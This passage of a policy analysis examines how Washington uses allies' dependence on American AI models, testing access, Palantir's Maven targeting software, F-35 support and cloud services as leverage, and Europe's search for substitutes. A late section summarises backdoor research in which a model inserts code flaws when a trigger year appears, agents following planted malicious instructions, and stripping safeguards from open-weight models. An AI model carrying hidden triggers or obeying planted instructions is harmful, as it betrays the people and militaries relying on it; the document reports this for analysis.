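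Private benefits may explain some of this. A government that tests a model before its release gets an early warning of what hackers will soon be able to do, and its officials gain expertise they can use at home. Britain probably also hoped to gain influence over AI policy, having hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023. The language tests fit this explanation, since Singapore has more reason than Canada to check how a model behaves in Malay.

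The prediction that governments will underfund safety research has held up better. Britain publishes many of its results, so anyone can use them for free, and most other members spend far less than Britain does. But nobody has worked out how much testing would be enough, so this is only weak evidence for the prediction.

The American government also expanded its work on AI testing in 2026. In May CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for testing 30 days before release. Chatham House reports that lobbying had cut this period from 90 days.

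Britain has paid for most of the testing, but this has not given it any right to the models it wants to test. The companies provide them voluntarily, and in 2026 the US government began deciding which foreigners could have them.

### Allies that gained and lost access to models

Allies had some access to Anthropic's most powerful models before the June order. Britain's institute tested an early version of Mythos in April and found that it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had also let hospitals, power and water companies, and other organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. In early June the company offered access to the EU after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost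 it within days.

At that month's G7 summit, the leaders of the other large democracies raised the cut-off with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They discussed a plan to let "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use the restricted models. The diplomats who described the talks to Reuters did not mention any safety or military conditions.

The order's legal basis was uncertain because it contradicted BIS's own advice on remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued, Mayer Brown reported. The US government withdrew the order on 30 June and has since relied more on requests. It had already asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By August the government also had to approve which organisations could use the two companies' restricted models,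 sources told CNBC. The White House insisted that the companies took part voluntarily (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic didn't explain its decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that at about the same time the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5, after months of talks, and OpenAI let the British test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

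Later that month it became clear that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the American government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they’re American companies". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

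The British institute evidently got at least some of its access back. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), which reports tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards turned off. Ordinary customers cannot turn these safeguards off.

The US government can withhold a model from a close ally without a law or even a formal order, because AI companies tend to do what it asks. But it is not known to have demanded anything from Britain in return for access, so the episode provides little evidence of whether threatening to withhold a model would change an ally's behaviour.

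It did change how some people saw the institute's future. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and might see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thought Britain could not rely on its institute's role for more than two more years. The October reversal makes that look too pessimistic, but the policy had changed twice in six weeks and could change again.

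### Trading access for safety commitments

Several researchers have proposed making supply depend on safety. Belfield, who proposed the joint AI project with allies, also suggested a treaty under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of powerful AI. In a 2023 paper, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a similar system, in which members would restrict trade with countries that lacked a certificate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued more modestly for building oversight into American supply deals, starting with the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

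In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would audit any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of compute. The institutes would examine the model, its security and how the company was run, and they could halt development if they found the risks unacceptable.

The counterinsurgency cases suggest that such conditions work best when the patron asks for something specific before it delivers. A patron could, for example, require an ally to let an outside institute test each powerful model for 30 days before release. The patron could then tell whether the ally had handed over the model. Access to a model on the developer's own servers would suit this method.

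Partners might refuse. The United States does not require its own developers to submit to such tests, so an ally could fairly ask why it should accept a stricter rule. With American encouragement, 35 governments signed a statement in June in favour of light regulation, and any of them could cite it when refusing. The governments most likely to agree are those with no advanced developers, which would give up nothing by promising to test powerful models but would also achieve very little. France and South Korea, which have developers of their own, would give up more and bargain harder.

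A partner could also meet a testing requirement without showing that its model is safe. The science of testing is still immature, and Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change in the wording of a question can significantly change a model's score. A developer that ran its own tests could choose the ones its model would pass. Outside testers would make this harder, but Britain's institute has acknowledged that tests cannot certify a system as safe. A defence ministry would also be much less willing than a company to hand its models to foreign testers.

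The last objection is that partners would turn to other suppliers. Chatham House observes that some countries already prefer Chinese models that anyone can download and no patron could withdraw. The threat to withdraw access is therefore weak when an ally only wants to translate documents or summarise reports. It is stronger in cybersecurity, where the newest models may find weaknesses that older ones miss. The EU spent months negotiating for Mythos and then accepted an older version, which suggests that it had found no good substitute.

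If Washington punished an ally by cutting off its testers' access to American models, it would also lose findings that make those models safer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion of Britain's institute from testing Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the institute had more capacity than CAISI. Washington would do better to delay the ally's access to chips, or its companies' access to new models, and let the testers continue.

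## European allies: dependence on American military software and the search for substitutes

Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands have money, engineers and arms industries of their own. None of them needs American grants, and each could hire a European company to write its military software. American leverage over them therefore depends on how much time and quality they would lose by switching suppliers.

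### How much Europe buys from American companies

European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has barely moved since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took most of that growth and by mid-2025 had 70 per cent of the market. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, had 2 per cent each. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told CNBC that it would be "incredibly difficult" for the Europeans to reverse the trend, because a leading provider has to keep investing on a huge scale.

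Europe depends even more on foreign chips and models. It makes the machines that print advanced chips but has no rival to Nvidia, so even its public supercomputers run on American processors. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. These shares are rough because Epoch's data covered only a minority of the world's clusters.

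### Maven at NATO headquarters

NATO finished buying an American AI system for its headquarters two weeks after the United States ended its March 2025 pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine.

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar tracks and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and its AI tools help officers find and select targets. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the NATO agency that handled the purchase, lists "intelligence fusion and targeting" first among the system's uses. The agency went from a statement of requirements to a contract in six months, which was unusually fast for NATO. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the agency did not disclose the price. The buyer was Allied Command Operations, which would direct NATO's forces in a war. Each member decides separately whether to buy Maven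 for its own army.

The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and can now run on NATO's classified network, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It had more than 10,000 users by the summer. It can work with any AI model, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta, so NATO could replace the model without replacing the platform.

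NATO staff operate the system. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs the project, said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls all software updates. AFCEA, the association that publishes SIGNAL Media, reported separately that Palantir's engineers supply the software and system models, while military users build their own applications on top.

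A country that gives NATO an image can mark it "not for targeting", and NATO's version of Maven will keep it out of the part of the system where officers choose targets. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the project's head of AI, said this prevents officers from using it there even by mistake. Data suppliers can therefore set limits on use that the software enforces, which chip suppliers cannot do. The limit is incomplete, since an officer can remember what was in an image seen elsewhere in Maven. But if Washington objected to a particular kind of strike, marking its satellite images would be a much narrower response than cutting off intelligence altogether.

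### What Palantir or Washington could withdraw

In October 2026 Ukraine reported that its terminals for Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. This made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks. American officials, Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. If they were right, this was an attempt to control how Ukraine used weapons it had built itself, but nobody has proved it.

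The disruption alarmed other European governments that rely on American technology. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, told Gray that neither the company nor the US government could turn off Maven, and that customers could run the system without any Palantir employees.

Mosley has a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible for software on NATO's own servers. It covers only a sudden shutdown, however, and Palantir could still stop supplying updates, repairs and engineers. The United States could probably force it to do so by requiring an export licence for new versions. It could also withhold American satellite data. Maven would keep working without that data, but it would show NATO's officers much less.

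Washington can influence NATO's use of the system more directly, through its officers. The alliance's supreme commander in Europe has always been an American, and two American officers lead the Maven team. This gives the United States a say in how the headquarters chooses targets, but no comparable say over a member that runs Maven for its own forces.

Some members have refused to do so, including Germany and France, which cited the risk of relying on an American company amid repeated quarrels between Trump and European leaders. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven and called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that these employees would be citizens of the customer's country with security clearance.

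### What the suppliers knew about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. They reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a senators' letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 dead. The US military's preliminary assessment found the United States responsible, according to WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In late June, Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and had seen nothing to make him believe it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Israel said it had no part in the strike.

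This strike shows how little the suppliers of a military AI system may know about its use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, and the Pentagon used the platform to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The strike doesn't test whether a patron can restrain an ally, because it was an American strike planned with American software.

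Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Iran school strike. *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) described a wider "knowledge gap" among executives who sell AI to the American military. Amodei also said that the use had not broken the company's rules, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because if Anthropic could not see what its model had done, it had to rely on its knowledge of military procedure, or on the military's word, to say that a human had decided.

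People with knowledge of the strike have given several explanations:

- **A wrong or misread target.** In March one source said the building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- **Old data and human error.** Former military officials said that people were to blame, not AI, because they had fed Maven outdated information, Military Times reported.
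- **Old data and too much trust in AI.** Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg in September that flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised their account. Erfan's headline goes further than the officials did.

The last two explanations overlap. The site had once been military, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some officers at US Central Command expected Maven to flag such outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

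How much the AI contributed is still unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believes a person made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

If Amodei and Petraeus are right, a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the school, because the military would already have been following that rule. The decisive mistake may have been in a database that neither software company controlled. Pentagon investigators needed months even though they had the records and could question the officers. If an ally had fired the missiles, Washington would have had to ask that ally for the records and the witnesses.

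### The F-35 without an off switch

Europeans had a similar argument earlier about the F-35, the American fighter that many of their air forces fly. After Washington paused its support for Ukraine in March 2025, newspapers in several countries asked whether the Pentagon could disable the aircraft remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the program told reporters, "There is no kill switch" (Fortune, 2025). According to The War Zone's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that this was possible, and that the F-35 was "not a remote-controlled aircraft".

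*US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, agrees that no switch exists but calls this "only partial comfort". An F-35 fleet needs spare parts from a shared international pool, regular software updates, and mission data, which helps the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If the mission data is not updated after an enemy introduces a new radar, a pilot may not recognise the threat. RUSI expects that a cut-off would quickly make the aircraft less effective and could eventually ground a whole fleet.

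The F-35 also relies on an American-designed logistics network to organise maintenance, supplies and mission planning. Israel is the only country allowed to operate a fully independent system, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025). Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, said Germany might consider cancelling its order if Washington restricted German F-35s as it had restricted Ukraine's F-16s.

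An ally's continuing need for software updates may be more useful to a patron than an off switch. Washington could delay one update, wait for a response and then release it. This is the kind of small, credible penalty that worked in the Philippines. But it would weaken the ally's whole fleet, including its ability to defend NATO, so it suits a serious dispute better than an objection to how the ally chose one target.

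### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May court staff told AP that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) also reported that Microsoft had not responded to a request for comment.

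Three weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court. According to Techzine, he said Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account. Both versions could be accurate, since Khan could lose his account while the court kept its service. It remains unclear who disconnected him, as heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* pointed out.

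Whoever did it, the episode showed that Washington can sanction a customer instead of building a switch into the product. The warrant was still in force at the end of 2025, so the sanctions had not achieved their main aim, but they did cost Microsoft business. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package developed for the German government.

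### Greenland

In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European NATO allies, including Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands, with tariffs that would last until they accepted an American purchase of Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. He dropped the threat four days later, after announcing the outline of a deal with NATO's secretary general.

He did not threaten to cut off software or cloud services, but European governments now had to consider that Washington might use their dependence in a dispute over an ally's territory. Later that month France announced that its civil servants would stop using Microsoft Teams and Zoom by 2027 and move to a French service. Work on that service and on most of Europe's larger programs had begun earlier, so the Greenland dispute probably strengthened a policy already under way.

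Denmark's purchases show how hard it is to act on such fears. In March 2025, after Trump renewed his claim to Greenland, the chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee said he regretted his part in buying F-35s. That September Denmark chose a Franco-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, but in October it decided to buy 16 more F-35s.

### European military software

Several governments now want a European replacement for Maven. The most detailed account is a Reuters report from November 2026, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*:

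| Country | Plan | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| France | Arcadia, a national platform with several suppliers | First contracts by the end of 2026, a version for use in the field by mid-2027 |
| Germany | A platform from a shortlist that leaves out Palantir | In use from 2027 |
| Netherlands | A combination of Dutch and other European software to replace Palantir's | Within two years |

A person familiar with the German shortlist said that none of the systems would match Palantir's, but they should meet about 80 per cent of the army's needs within a year. Helsing, a German defence company, had just presented a rival system called Clarity. The company offered to deliver an early version within months to the German brigade in Lithuania, which would be close to the front in a war with Russia, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026).

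Europe already makes some military command software, including SitaWare, a system from the Danish company Systematic that NATO uses. Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability for land command and control* reported that NATO declared it ready for initial use in June 2025. But no European product yet has Palantir's scale or combat record. The Dutch procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, complained that European expertise is "very fragmented". If every country buys its own platform, their armies may also struggle to exchange data, a problem NATO chose Maven partly to avoid.

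Unlike the European countries that are leaving Palantir, Britain signed a three-year agreement with the company in 2025. On 27 November 2026, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology, according to *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026).

### Clouds and computing power

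The European Commission invited bids in October 2025 for "sovereign" cloud services for EU institutions, worth up to €180 million over six years. That averages at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05 per cent of the European cloud market. A European Parliament (2025) briefing listed stronger measures, including "Buy European" clauses in public contracts.

American companies have responded with their own sovereign clouds. Amazon is spending €7.8 billion on a separate European cloud in Germany, with European staff. *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, argues that even with these clouds, customers cannot be sure that their data will stay confidential or that the service will continue. A Microsoft executive told French senators under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities.

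Armed forces can also run American software on their own isolated systems. In 2025 the German military's IT company ordered a version of Google's cloud that runs in its own data centres with no connection to the internet. Google cannot switch that system off remotely, although the German military will still want Google's updates.

Europe's plans for computing power are larger. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Five would have about 500,000, as many as the United States planned to let the United Arab Emirates import every year. By June 2025, companies and governments had proposed 76 projects. The most visible result so far is smaller: the JUPITER supercomputer in western Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

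These projects still leave Europe dependent on American chips, but losing access to new chips would do harm much more slowly than losing access to rented compute. Washington has already treated some EU members as less trusted buyers than others. Its Diffusion Rule, since abandoned, would have capped chip sales to Poland but not to Germany.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of large AI models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models, which gives France a supplier under French law. Mistral still needs foreign hardware, and it announced in 2025 that its data centre near Paris would start with 18,000 Nvidia chips.

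Open-weight models are a cheaper way to escape this dependence. Their developers publish the weights, so a defence ministry can download a model, run it on a disconnected network and adapt it with secret data. When Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models for part of June 2026, the restriction did not affect anyone running a downloaded model.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best American ones. In 2025, regulators in Italy and Germany acted against Chinese developer DeepSeek's app over its handling of users' personal data. That objection does not apply to a copy of the model that a ministry runs on its own servers, because the copy need not send anything to China.

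Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry for an army. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An army that downloaded a foreign model could test it for years without finding such a trigger. A carelessly made model could do as much harm as a sabotaged one. In 2025 the American government's testing centre found that AI agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The centre was comparing American products with foreign rivals, so independent tests would be more persuasive. No European army is publicly known to use a Chinese model for targeting.

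Open weights can also weaken safety practice, because a customer can remove the model's safeguards by retraining it.

### How good a substitute has to be

Critics of using leverage argue that allies who fear a cut-off will find other suppliers, and the leverage will be lost. Synergy's cloud figures suggest that this happens slowly, if at all. Europeans worried about American cloud companies for years while the European share halved, and Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that no European company would leave them completely that year. But Synergy's figures stop in 2025, too early to show any effect from Greenland. They also mostly reflect the choices of private businesses, while a defence ministry that wants independence needs only one adequate supplier.

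A substitute may be adequate even if it is well short of equal to the American product. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ally would lose 100 units of value if it were cut off from Maven today and 15 if it complied with an American demand about targeting. It expects a 90 per cent chance that Washington would detect a breach and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then cut it off. Its expected loss from defiance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or 45, which is more than 15, so it complies. Once it has a substitute that covers 80 per cent of its needs, it would lose only about 20 if it were cut off. The expected loss from defiance falls to 9, which is less than 15, so it ignores the demand even though the American product is still clearly better.

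The calculation is crude, because the missing fifth might include what the army needs most, and the German estimate comes from one anonymous source. It also leaves out American satellites and chips, which Europe would take much longer to replace. Still, if France, Germany and the Netherlands keep to their timetables, American leverage over allied military software could shrink within two years while American companies keep most of the cloud market.

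If Washington lost that leverage, it would have gained little from it. It has not publicly asked a European ally, in return for software, to limit its use of military AI or test it more carefully. European governments were seeking substitutes in response to how Washington had treated Ukraine, the court and Denmark. EU law would not require such limits or testing either, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. If Germany used Helsing's software to choose targets, the limits would come from German law, the laws of war and any terms in Helsing's contract.
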